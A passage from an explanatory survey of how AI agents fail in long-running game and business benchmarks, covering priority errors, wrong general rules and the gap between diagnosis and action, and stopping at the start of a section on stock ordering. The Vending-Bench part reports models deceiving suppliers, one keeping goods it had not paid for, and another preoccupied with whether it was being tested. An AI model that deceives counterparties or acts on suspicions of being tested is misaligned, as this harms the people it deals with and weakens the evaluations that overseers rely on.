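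In *LLM-PySC2*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o-mini play *StarCraft II*, a war game in which players build an economy and an army while defending themselves. They concluded that models "fail to identify the important aspect of the situation", but the agents' win rates point at least as strongly to difficulty controlling units. With simplified controls, the agents won 92% of their games at the third of seven difficulty levels. When additional agents had to direct groups of units in detail, with the economy run as before, they won none. Li and colleagues attributed this to frequent mistakes in commanding the units. An agent can make such mistakes even when it has correctly judged which problem matters most, so a defeat alone is weak evidence of misjudgment.

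### A year with a vending machine

Running a small business involves the same choices over a longer period. In *Vending-Bench 2*, by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, orders stock by email and sets prices. Its score is the money in its account at the end. The second version added suppliers who try to cheat, deliveries that arrive late or never, and customers who demand refunds, according to a short description of the same name by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

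Some problems need action sooner than others. An empty slot in a vending machine loses sales every day, while a supplier's bankruptcy may cost nothing until the stock runs out. But if the remaining stock will last six days and a new delivery takes five, the agent has only one day to find another supplier.

In the first version of the benchmark, from 2025, runs often collapsed after a small misunderstanding. An agent would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, then pursue some side issue instead of selling. In one run, a Claude model tried to report the machine's $2 daily fee to the FBI as cybercrime. It believed it had closed the business, so it thought the fee was theft, although it still owed the money. The fee mattered far less than the sales the agent was losing, but the poor priority followed from the false belief, since a closed business would have had no sales to lose.

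Later models do much better. The table combines the late September 2026 leaderboard with Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each balance is an average over the number of runs shown.

| Model | Runs | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6 | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | 6 | $10,537 |
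| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | $9,235 |

Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times the best model's result, but people did not achieve that score. The final balance also depends on pricing, bargaining and stock control, so the gap doesn't show how much money the model lost by ranking problems badly.

The score also determines whose losses count. All three models in the September test deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. Most business owners would rank honest dealing above the price of a shipment, but the benchmark measures only money, so an agent that cheats profitably scores as if it had the right priorities.

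In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th on a benchmark in which AI models run a vending machine for a year. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item summarising a post by Andon Labs, describes the model as preoccupied with whether it was taking a test. The model recognised the benchmark and recalled from the benchmark's paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up and customers' complaints for exam questions. Meanwhile, it bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

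The suspicions were partly correct, since suppliers in the benchmark can cheat or go bankrupt, according to its description. But the agent would need to find another supplier whether a bankruptcy was staged or real. It focused on whether the events were real when it should have focused on what it was paying for stock. This reading fits the account, but the small orders may instead have been a deliberate precaution to limit the loss if a supplier never delivered, and the precaution turned out to be too expensive.

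### A threat that costs nothing until the end

*Civilization VI* is a turn-based strategy game in which a player builds an empire over up to 330 turns and can win in six ways, including through science, culture and diplomacy. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke*, a June 2026 blog post by the developer of a text interface to the game, describes a game that an agent seemed to be winning. By the midgame, the agent had a dominant trade network, alliances on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach. Meanwhile, over about a hundred turns, French culture had spread to every city on the map. By the time the agent recognised the threat, it had no peaceful way to stop the spread, and every counter-measure it tried failed. On turn 305, it destroyed Toulouse with nuclear weapons. France still won, through a different type of victory from the one the agent was trying to block.

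A rival's progress towards victory resembles problem B. It may do the player no harm for a hundred turns and then lose them the game, and the remedies take many turns to work. The agent focused on trade and alliances, which brought steady benefits, when it should have checked how close its rivals were to winning. When it changed its priorities late in the game, it picked the wrong threat. This is one author's account of a single game, so it illustrates the error but does not show how common it is. It also does not show that an earlier response would have worked, given that the agent's countermeasures failed.

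*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 complete games played through the interface in April 2026 against the game's built-in opponents. The agent learns about most of the game only by calling a tool to request the information. Every agent had the same playbook, with instructions to check progress towards all six kinds of victory every 20 turns. The agents checked once every 30 to 75 turns, and they lost 20 of the 23 games. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed a rival's approaching victory at least 20 turns before the end.

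| Model | Games | Defeats | Checked in the last 20 turns | Did not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 23 | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The eight defeats without a check are 40% of the total, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 61%. The sample is too small to rank the models, and Andrews and colleagues do not try to.

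The agents mostly attended to their own units and cities. Checks on victory progress made up between 0.05% and 0.29% of their tool calls, depending on the model. With calls about diplomacy and other strategic matters included, the share was at most 2.13%, and it did not rise towards the end of the game, when a rival's victory was closest.

The interface may have encouraged this. In a sample turn, the agent asks for a list of its units and receives a warning about a barbarian warrior three tiles away. It attacks the warrior to protect an undefended settler, then notes in its diary that Babylon leads by 47 points. Both are reasonable responses. But over hundreds of turns, routine unit reports keep including such local warnings, while the agent sees nothing about a rival's progress towards victory unless it asks. Andrews and colleagues did not test other ways of presenting the information, so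 the size of this effect is unknown.

The blog post calls the underlying problem the *sensorium effect*: an agent that perceives only through separate requests misses whatever it does not think to request. A human player sees the map, notifications and moving units all at once. In another game in the post, an agent playing India built a strong scientific economy while France spread Catholicism across the map for 76 turns. The agent had tools for tracking religion and was under standing instructions to use them.

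### Competing constraints

Agents can also misjudge priorities when nothing in the environment is getting worse. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of small trained agents into eight types. In one of them, *constraint prioritisation failure*, the agent recognises several constraints in its instructions but misjudges their relative importance, so it violates a core one to satisfy a secondary one. For example, an agent told to buy a nut-free cake, preferably with blue icing, might choose a blue cake that contains nuts.

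Choosing which requirement to give up, as the shopping agent must, is a narrower skill than ranking problems by the harm that delay would cause. It doesn't require estimating when a harm will arrive or how long a repair will take, so an agent could be good at one of these skills and poor at the other.

Xi and colleagues show the frequency of this failure only in charts, and their discussion focuses on other errors. Confirmation bias, in which an agent becomes sure of its answer and stops checking, accounted for more than 10% of failures in every setting. In an online shopping environment, contradictions and forgotten results made up 4.3% of failures among agents trained there and 21.9% among agents trained elsewhere.

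Another language model, GPT-5-mini, labelled the failed runs. To label a run a constraint prioritisation failure, it had to determine that the agent had recognised the core constraint but misjudged its importance. An agent that overlooked the constraint altogether could buy the same cake, so the distinction between the two errors depends heavily on how GPT-5-mini interpreted each run.

### Telling bad ranking from other causes

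Whenever an agent works on the wrong problem, the cause is uncertain. The agent may have ranked the problems badly, but it may also never have received the signal about the more important one, lost that signal in a long context or followed instructions that favoured another goal.

CivBench is the strongest of these studies on missing signals because its logs record every request for information. In eight defeats, the agent had a tool that would have revealed the danger but did not use it in the last 20 turns. But an agent also chooses between problems when it chooses what to check. If it asks about its units hundreds of times and about its rivals five times, it has in effect given the rivals low priority, though the logs cannot show whether it ever weighed one against the other.

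In the other 12 defeats, the agent checked in the last 20 turns and still lost. It may have treated the warning as unimportant, or it may have responded sensibly when defeat was already unavoidable. Andrews and colleagues did not establish that more checking would have prevented any of the defeats, but they released the full logs, so researchers could examine what each agent did after the warning.

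Sometimes the agents' stated priorities were right, but they did not act on them. For example, agents wrote plans in their diaries, such as "Check victory progress", that they did not carry out within ten turns. This is closer to the knowing-doing gap than to a ranking error.

Long contexts are harder to rule out as a cause. A year of Vending-Bench 2 produces many millions of tokens of text, and a *Civilization* game involves thousands of tool calls. Neither test varied the length of the history while holding the situation fixed. In the first Vending-Bench, collapses were not clearly connected to when the context window filled up. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the agent failed because old information had dropped out. But the agent may still have overlooked a fact that was in its context, as Jiang and colleagues found in household tasks.

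The CivBench playbook weakens the case for blaming the instructions, because it explicitly included the checks that agents skipped. But it is more than 200 lines long and also has targets for exploration and for the number of cities, such as four or five by turn 100. Agents may have followed the targets they could act on immediately. The playbook's writers had also softened earlier if-then rules into advice, and they didn't run a controlled comparison of the two versions, or of play with and without a playbook.

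In tests with a running clock, slow reasoning can also make an agent miss a deadline that it ranked correctly. In Gaia2, set in a simulated phone environment, messages and other events arrive while the agent is still reasoning. *Civilization* does not advance until the player ends the turn, so slow reasoning cannot explain the missed checks there.

There is therefore little direct evidence on how well agents rank problems. A better test would resemble the invented example with problems A and B. The agent would see both problems in its latest observation, with their costs, deadlines and repair times, and would state its estimates and its choice before acting. The researchers would then move B's deadline from turn two to turn three and change nothing else. An agent that ranks well should switch from starting with B to starting with A. If it gives the right figures but does not switch, its ranking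 is wrong. If its figures are wrong, the error is in its beliefs. If it names the right problem but works on the other, it has failed to act on a correct judgment.

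## When general knowledge is wrong for the environment

An agent may have the right priorities and still fail because it relies on a general rule that is false in its particular environment. In the kitchen example, the agent turned the wrong knob and noted that the hob was off. Suppose it chose that knob because knobs usually sit in the same order as the burners they control. On this hob they don't, but the rule works in most kitchens, so the agent sees no reason to check it. When the pan stays hot, the agent can attribute the heat to metal cooling slowly and keep relying on the rule.

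### What revising a rule requires

To correct the mistake, the agent needs a hypothesis about this particular hob, an action that could refute it, and a new plan if the hypothesis is false. Choosing the action is hard because many checks give much the same result whether or not the hypothesis is true.

Say the agent is 95% sure that it turned off the right burner, and it checks the pan after one minute. (These figures are invented.) A pan on a cold burner would still be hot after a minute with probability 0.8, and a pan on a lit burner would certainly be hot. By Bayes' rule, a hot reading lowers the agent's confidence only to

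0.95 × 0.8 ÷ (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.94

After ten minutes, a pan on a cold burner would have only a 0.02 probability of still being hot, so a hot reading would lower the agent's confidence to about 0.28. The agent would learn almost nothing by checking the sensor every few seconds for the first minute. It could instead turn another knob and watch whether the burner goes out. That is much quicker than waiting ten minutes, but it is a write action and might light a different burner.

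### Unfamiliar games mistaken for familiar ones

ARC Prize is the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. In May 2026 it examined 160 recorded runs by two models. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, used coding agents to compare each run's reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that both models repeatedly explained what they saw in terms of games they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong.

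In the game ls20, the player has to work out combinations of keys, but GPT-5.5 treated it as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. In cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it to reproduce a target picture, but GPT-5.5 mistook the game for a sand simulation or for Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading one colour across a board. In both cases, the model formed a theory of the whole game from a small visual resemblance, then wasted actions on moves that made sense only under that theory.

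Early success can keep an agent from noticing that its theory of the environment is false. Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of the game ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The game was about pushing and matching shapes, but the first level was forgiving enough that the model could win with the wrong theory, so the win didn't show which theory was right. On the second level, the model kept clicking on targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

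In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but never settled on it, and went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize found that borrowing from known games was a less common failure in these runs than noticing what an action did but not building a general rule from it. In cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen by step 6 that one action turned the bucket and another dipped it, but it never connected the two. The analysis gives no counts for these failures, and GPT-5.5's explanations come from a special test mode that prompted the model to describe its thinking.

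Some of the confusion may have come from the harness. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A model that has to interpret a game afresh before every move has many more chances to mistake it for another one. OpenAI tested a newer model than the two in the traces, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their trouble had the same cause.

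The problem has also become less severe. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was describing unfamiliar games in compact rules of its own and scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

### Twenty games with hidden rules

A model can win many games by recalling how they work, which makes it hard to tell learning from memory. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu et al., 2026) contains 20 new text games whose rules are either unknown or contrary to common sense. In one of them, the player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work doesn't help. An agent receives a goal and a list of valid actions, and has to discover the rules from the results of its actions. It plays each game for five episodes, or ten in the five hardest games. The model's weights never change, so the agent's harness determines what it remembers between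 episodes.

Ten of the games are *fixed*, so every episode uses the same map or set of recipes. In the other ten, which are *re-shuffled*, the characters, objects or layout change but the underlying rule stays the same. A player who memorised the winning moves could therefore do well in a fixed game and badly in a re-shuffled one.

Li and colleagues divide each score by a reference score for the game, usually the best possible, and multiply by 100. They then calculate four metrics:

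- *Max* is the highest score in a trial, averaged over three independent trials.
- *Mean* is the average score over all episodes.
- *Learning gain* is the average of the last episodes minus the average of the first ones, using two episodes at each end in a five-episode game and three in a ten-episode game.
- *Learning slope* is the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores, in points per episode.

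For example, an agent that scored 20, 30, 50, 60 and 60 in every trial would have a Max of 60, a Mean of 44, a learning gain of 60 − 25 = 35 and a learning slope of 11. The five hardest games count three times as much as the others in the overall averages.

| Player | Max | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
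| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Best five humans in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 22.2 | 5.66 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | 14.5 | 3.71 |
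| All humans | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 9.2 | 1.83 |

An agent can raise its Max score through repeated attempts as well as through learning. Claude Opus 5 reached a Max of 53.4 with no memory between episodes, even though its scores fell slightly over time. Learning gain and learning slope better measure whether an agent used its experience. By those measures, Qwen 3.8 Max improved more than Claude Opus 5.5, which started higher.

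In some cases, the harness mattered as much as the model. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenCode to Codex, which OpenAI built for its own models, raised its Max by 17.3 points. This gain is larger than the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had a Max of 72.0 in OpenCode.

The logs contain examples of good and bad revision. In *Poisoner*, the player chooses dishes for a king and has to infer his tastes from what he accepts and refuses. Kimi K3 compared the dishes he had accepted and concluded that sourness made no difference. When he then accepted a dish that wasn't hot, it ruled out temperature and tested salt next. In three of its five episodes, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets, although the king sometimes refused it and the menu kept changing.

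Claude Opus 5 was especially careful in one run of *Model Auditor*, where the player predicts the outputs of a hidden machine. It wrote a program to find rules that fitted the observations, and in the next episode it also checked whether any other solution fitted equally well. Both episodes scored 100. The same model was much less careful in *GemForge*, where the player combines ingredients and gems to make more valuable gems. After one failed combination, it wrote "never combine tier-3 gems", treated its list of recipes as complete and repeated a plan worth 426 points, although the best possible score is 791.

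### Comparing agents with people

Li and colleagues conclude that the best human players still reach higher peaks than any agent, but their figures support this only weakly. The human score of 84.3 combines the best result among 21 to 30 players in each game, so it usually comes from different people in different games. The agents' scores are averages over three trials, not the best of them. The human lead over Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code is 2.5 points, which is smaller than the 4.4-point standard deviation of that agent's score between trials. Most of the agents did far better than the average human participant.

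Claude Opus 5.5's Mean of 61.0 is also higher than the 53.5 of the best humans and the 47.1 of the top five. Agents were steadier and tended to keep a strategy once it worked. Humans had the highest learning slope in the table, 7.33, but some of the selected players completed fewer episodes than the agents did, which makes slopes hard to compare.

Li and colleagues suggest that people reach higher peak scores than agents because they explore more. In fixed games, they rated the similarity of action sequences in successive episodes from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning identical. The top three humans averaged 0.54 and agents averaged 0.66. After a drop in score, the humans set a new personal best in the next episode 13 of 39 times (33%), compared with 52 of 238 times (22%) for the agents.

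The second comparison is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the human figure runs from about 21% to 49%, which includes the agents' rate. Li and colleagues also chose these players for their high peaks, so the players were bound to have set more records than typical ones. The agents were six set-ups of Claude Opus 5 outside its usual coding harness, and one kept no memory between episodes. People stop testing too. In *Model Auditor*, one of the two best players used 40 probes in the first episode, 17 in each of the next two, then one, then none. The other had stopped probing by the third episode.

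### Keeping the evidence or only the lesson

An agent that plays repeatedly can keep a complete record of earlier episodes or reduce them to lessons. Complete records grow long, and agents may then overlook what is in them, as Jiang and colleagues found in household tasks. Lessons are short, but an agent may keep a wrong one after discarding the evidence that would correct it.

Li and colleagues compared several ways of doing this with the model held fixed. One places the full histories in the prompt. *Reflexion* has the model write short lessons after each episode. *EvoTest* rewrites the agent's instructions between episodes, along with a small program that extracts the game state. The table gives Max for all games and for each type, and the learning gain over all games.

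| Model | Method | All games | Fixed | Re-shuffled | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Full histories | 63.3 | 56.7 | 70.7 | 16.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Reflexion | 61.6 | 57.0 | 66.8 | 14.8 |
| Kimi K3 | EvoTest | 62.4 | 55.1 | 70.7 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Full histories | 60.9 | 56.9 | 65.5 | 11.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Reflexion | 64.8 | 55.5 | 75.5 | 11.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | EvoTest | 66.1 | 61.3 | 71.7 | 9.4 |
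| GPT-5 Mini | Full histories | 48.7 | 44.8 | 53.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Reflexion | 53.5 | 44.3 | 63.9 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | EvoTest | 47.5 | 41.1 | 54.7 | 7.4 |

With Kimi K3, full histories came first or joint first on all four metrics. Li and colleagues attribute this to the risk of turning an incomplete understanding into a rule that the agent follows in later episodes. Their example is a run of *GemForge* by Claude Opus 5 with EvoTest. The agent had tried only one fusion, jade with opal, which produced slag. By the fifth episode, its instructions banned all fusions of that level and the next one up, including combinations it had never tried. It scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83. The score had stopped rising by the third episode, so the ban in the fifth can't have caused the plateau, but it would have kept the agent there.

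Full histories did not have this advantage with Claude Opus 5, which reached higher peaks with EvoTest and Reflexion. Even with Kimi K3, full histories led EvoTest in Max by less than a point, well within the variation between trials, though the difference in learning gain was much larger. EvoTest and full histories had the same Mean (48.0), so EvoTest probably made its gains in the first few episodes and then stopped improving.

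Written lessons seem to help most when the game changes. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5 Mini, Reflexion and full histories had almost the same Max in fixed games, but Reflexion's was at least 10 points higher in re-shuffled ones. A record of winning moves is useful if the same situation returns, but when the menu changes, the agent needs to know why a dish succeeded, and a written lesson may state this directly. This explanation is tentative because Kimi K3's results don't show the same pattern.

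Li and colleagues propose linking each stored rule to the episodes it came from, so that an agent could recheck the evidence when a new result doesn't fit the rule. In *GemForge*, the link would have shown that the ban on fusion was based on one pair of gems.

They also found that OpenCode did better than these methods when Kimi K3 or Claude Opus 5 was the model, because it lets the model decide when to review old results or run a calculation. But GPT-5 Mini had a Max of only 34.0 in OpenCode, compared with 48.7 in the simple set-up without memory between episodes, so the freedom to investigate seems to help only models that can use it.

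### Rules that an agent can only infer

In some environments, general knowledge is insufficient but not wrong. *OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes four such environments, each with a different mathematical kind of hidden rule. Its standard set has 120 tasks.

In *Turn On Lights*, the agent has to light every bulb in a network, but switching one bulb may change others according to hidden logical rules. The rules are new in each task, so the agent can't reuse an old solution. In *AI Trading*, random noise obscures the factors that drive share prices. In *Repo System*, the agent has to get a software project running by installing packages. Installing a missing package is normally a good response to an error message, but here the system may also remove a conflicting package and break another part of the project.

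In *Energy Dispatch*, a single observation may not be enough to refute a rule. The agent decides each day how much power to order from thermal, wind and solar plants and how to use a battery. Wind and solar plants deliver roughly the amount ordered multiplied by an efficiency that rises and falls in a hidden cycle. If wind efficiency is 0.8, an order for 100 units delivers about 80. An agent that assumes plants deliver what it orders could dismiss one shortfall as bad luck. It has to compare orders with deliveries over many days to find the cycle, but repeated failures to meet demand end the run.

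Xu and colleagues tested more than 15 models. The best, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had a success rate of 44.17%, which they describe as far below human level. Google has released several stronger models since. The hidden rules in these tasks were mostly impossible to guess, so failures usually had more to do with an agent's ability to experiment and draw conclusions than with misleading knowledge. Learn2Play tests agents on both difficulties at once. Its comparisons vary the model, the harness, the memory and the instance, but an agent could score low in the game about promotion because it trusted in hard work or just because it experimented badly.

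### Practice at an obscure board game

*Earthborne Rangers* is a card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Epoch AI chose it for its EBR-bench benchmark because models are unlikely to have memorised such an obscure game, and because it requires both strategy and tactics but little spatial reasoning. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part that the benchmark covers, and mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs. Agents had the rulebook and could take notes. They played the opening segment 10 or 30 times, and only the last fifth of their playthroughs counted towards the score.

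Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) found that practice barely improved the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which stayed far below an expert's 20 out of 21 objectives. The agents kept rushing towards objectives without first dealing with threats. Threats cause fatigue, which uses up the player's cards and shortens the day. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets 15 rounds a day, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 and got fewer than eight.

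The models also explored little. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck, and the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. The player picks one of four backgrounds, one of four specialties and one of two roles, which gives 32 basic types of deck. Most playthroughs were reserved for learning, so the models had good reason to try many types, but each model used a single type in at least half of those playthroughs. Newer models did not explore more than older ones. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Claude Opus 4.8.

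The July finding no longer holds. Epoch AI's current benchmark page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, defines learning as the difference between an agent's score after ten playthroughs and its score in a separate run with only two. This difference was zero or negative for the July models. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs, which seems to be a stricter standard than a gain in one setting.

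Notes were an important part of the change. An outside audit in July found that agents left contradictions and many irrelevant anecdotes in their notes. Epoch AI decided not to force agents to tidy their notes because it wanted to measure whether they would do so on their own. It has since seen more capable models take better notes and learn more.

A high score can also come from one discovery. Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. Earlier models had used the card without finding out what it could do, but the best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI then banned it because it let players avoid fatigue and slow travel, the parts of the game that take the most skill. Finding the card's full use still took the kind of exploration that agents in July had mostly failed to do.

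### What prior knowledge saves

Agents still need general knowledge to form hypotheses. Kimi K3 could test salt and temperature in *Poisoner* because it already knew that people care about them. An agent without that knowledge would also have had to consider the length of each dish's name and the dish's position on the menu. Epoch AI likewise expected the July models to beat many inexperienced people on their first playthrough, even though the models didn't improve afterwards.

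When a rule holds, further testing also wastes actions. In *SynergyCorp*, another of the Learn2Play games, the player has to please a series of bosses. Three agents faced the same new bosses with 30 actions each. Claude Opus 5 had learned in earlier episodes which objects on a boss's desk went with which preferences, so it often chose well immediately, and it scored 137, the maximum. Gemini 3.5 Flash used one action to test each boss and scored 84. Claude Sonnet 5 scored only 67 because it used several actions on each boss to test what it could have inferred.

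Whether an agent should test a rule before relying on it depends on the stakes. Suppose the rule holds with probability *p*, the agent loses *L* if it acts on the rule when it is false, and it loses *c* by running a conclusive test. If the test would let the agent avoid the whole loss *L*, it is worth running when (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than *c*. With *p* = 0.95 and *c* = 1, the agent should test if a mistake would lose it 200, but not if it would lose 10. If the agent will rely on the rule ten times and would otherwise repeat the mistake each time, the loss of 10 becomes 100 and the test is worthwhile. Agents that play many episodes should therefore test more at the start than agents with a single attempt.

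Learn2Play's games include rules chosen to defy expectations, so *p* is much lower there than in most offices or kitchens. An agent that fails in them may be relying on rules that work well elsewhere. The stronger criticism concerns what agents do after a rule has failed, and it applies equally to rules they made up themselves. The agent inferred its ban on fusing gems from one bad result in the game, not from general knowledge. It then didn't test the ban further, just as another agent might not test its assumption that the knobs on a hob are in the usual order.

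## Correct diagnosis, wrong action

An agent can have the facts, the right priorities and sound assumptions and still choose the wrong action. This failure is called the knowing-doing gap. The kitchen agent shows it if it writes "the hob is on and the pan is overheating" and then sets out another fork.

To measure the gap between diagnosis and action, researchers need to know what the agent believed, which action that belief called for and what the agent did, but only what the agent did is easy to record.

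### Knowing NetHack and playing it

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *BALROG* using NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master and the hardest of the benchmark's six games. Outside the game, they asked seven models five questions about it, such as what happens to a player who eats rotten food (it can kill the player) or climbs the stairs on the first level (the player leaves the dungeon and the game ends). They marked the answers by hand and compared them with how the models played.

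GPT-4o correctly described rotten food as very dangerous but often died from eating it. Models also left the dungeon soon after starting, although when asked, they could explain that leaving ends the game. Some died from overeating even though their prompt advised against it.

The comparison shows that the model contained the knowledge, but not that it retrieved it when choosing an action. A question about the dangers of rotten food prompts the model to recall them, but nothing in the game does. The agents also had to name their next action without reasoning first. Some may have lost track of how old their food was, which would be a failure to follow the state of the game.

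The scores were low. GPT-4o did best over the six games, with an average of 32%, and o1-preview did best on NetHack, with 1.57%. For NetHack, Paglieri and colleagues used records of human games to work out how often players who reached a given dungeon level or experience level went on to win. They scored each model by the better of its two levels, so the figure is not the share of the game completed. All the models also had trouble with exploration and long-term planning, so the scores don't measure how much the knowing-doing gap hurt performance.

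The public leaderboard that Paglieri and colleagues keep for newer models has the same limitation, because it ranks them by average completion over the six games. In three of the games, according to Epoch AI, a run scores either 0 or 100. A model could move up the leaderboard by navigating mazes more reliably and still eat rotten food. To find out whether the gap has closed, researchers would have to ask current models the same questions and compare the answers with how the models play.

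### Calculating one choice and making another

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, made the comparison much more direct by having the model work out the right action immediately before acting. They used a *multi-armed bandit*, where a player repeatedly chooses between buttons that give random rewards with different averages. The player must divide its presses between the best button so far and others that might be better.

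A standard solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. In its usual form, it gives each button the value

average reward so far + √(2 ln *t* ÷ *n*)

where *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of presses of that button. The player presses the button with the highest value. For example, suppose that after 12 presses, one button has averaged 0.5 over ten presses and another has averaged 0.3 over two. Their values are about 1.2 and 1.9, so the rule favours the second button because the player knows less about it. A button that the player has never pressed comes before both.

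Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, to write out this rule, calculate the values and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses each. They counted its reasoning as correct if it identified the button with the highest value. An action was *optimal* if the model pressed that button, and *greedy* if it pressed the highest-valued button among those it had tried. The table gives percentages of all decisions.

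| Reasoning | Greedy action | Optimal action | Other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Incorrect | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Schmied and colleagues report that 87% of the reasoning was correct, although the top row adds up to about 90%. The model chose the greedy action in 58% of all decisions and in 64% of those with correct reasoning. Correct reasoning did help. The model took the optimal action 24% of the time when its reasoning was correct, compared with 6% when it was wrong.

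Under these definitions, a greedy action can differ from the optimal one only if the model has never pressed the highest-valued button. The typical error was therefore to work out that it should try a new button and then press a familiar one. This fits the study's other finding that, in games with ten buttons, the model tried an average of only 6.5 and mostly stopped trying new ones after the first ten presses.

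Pressing a familiar button does not always sacrifice much reward. UCB explores heavily at first, which increases total reward only if the game is long enough. With 20 buttons and 50 presses, the two larger Gemma2 models lost less reward than UCB did. The 58% figure is firm evidence that the model failed to act on a rule it had just applied correctly, but it doesn't measure how much reward the model lost as a result.

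### What training changed

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller Gemma2 models, which have 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each model wrote out its reasoning, pressed a button and received the reward. Training made the reasoning and actions that led to higher rewards more likely. After 30,000 updates, both models lost less reward than before, and the share of buttons the 2B model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a reward for pressing untried buttons during training raised the share tried further, from 50% to 70%.

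They conclude that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but their main evidence is indirect. They measured the gap in the untrained 27B model and then trained the other two models, for which they report exploration and lost reward but do not repeat the comparison between calculated values and actions. Training might have made a model explore more without making it any better at choosing the actions its own calculations favor.

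When Schmied and colleagues had the agent try every button once at the start, the 27B model nearly matched UCB without any training. This suggests that the model could choose well among buttons it had tried, and had trouble specifically with acting on a conclusion that favoured an untried one.

The same training raised the 2B model's average result at tic-tac-toe against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win every time. Leading models were poor at this game then, but *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 now play it almost perfectly. All three lost all ten of their Connect Four games against a search program. Rada and Lisý graded the results but not the models' beliefs about each position, so a loss could mean that the model missed a threat or that it saw the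 threat and didn't block it.

### Twenty-six weeks of ordering stock

A formula gives the right choice at every step of a bandit problem, but in a business the right choice depends on prices, delays and events that the agent can only infer. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tests agents in a business setting and, unlike Vending-Bench, also grades what they believe.

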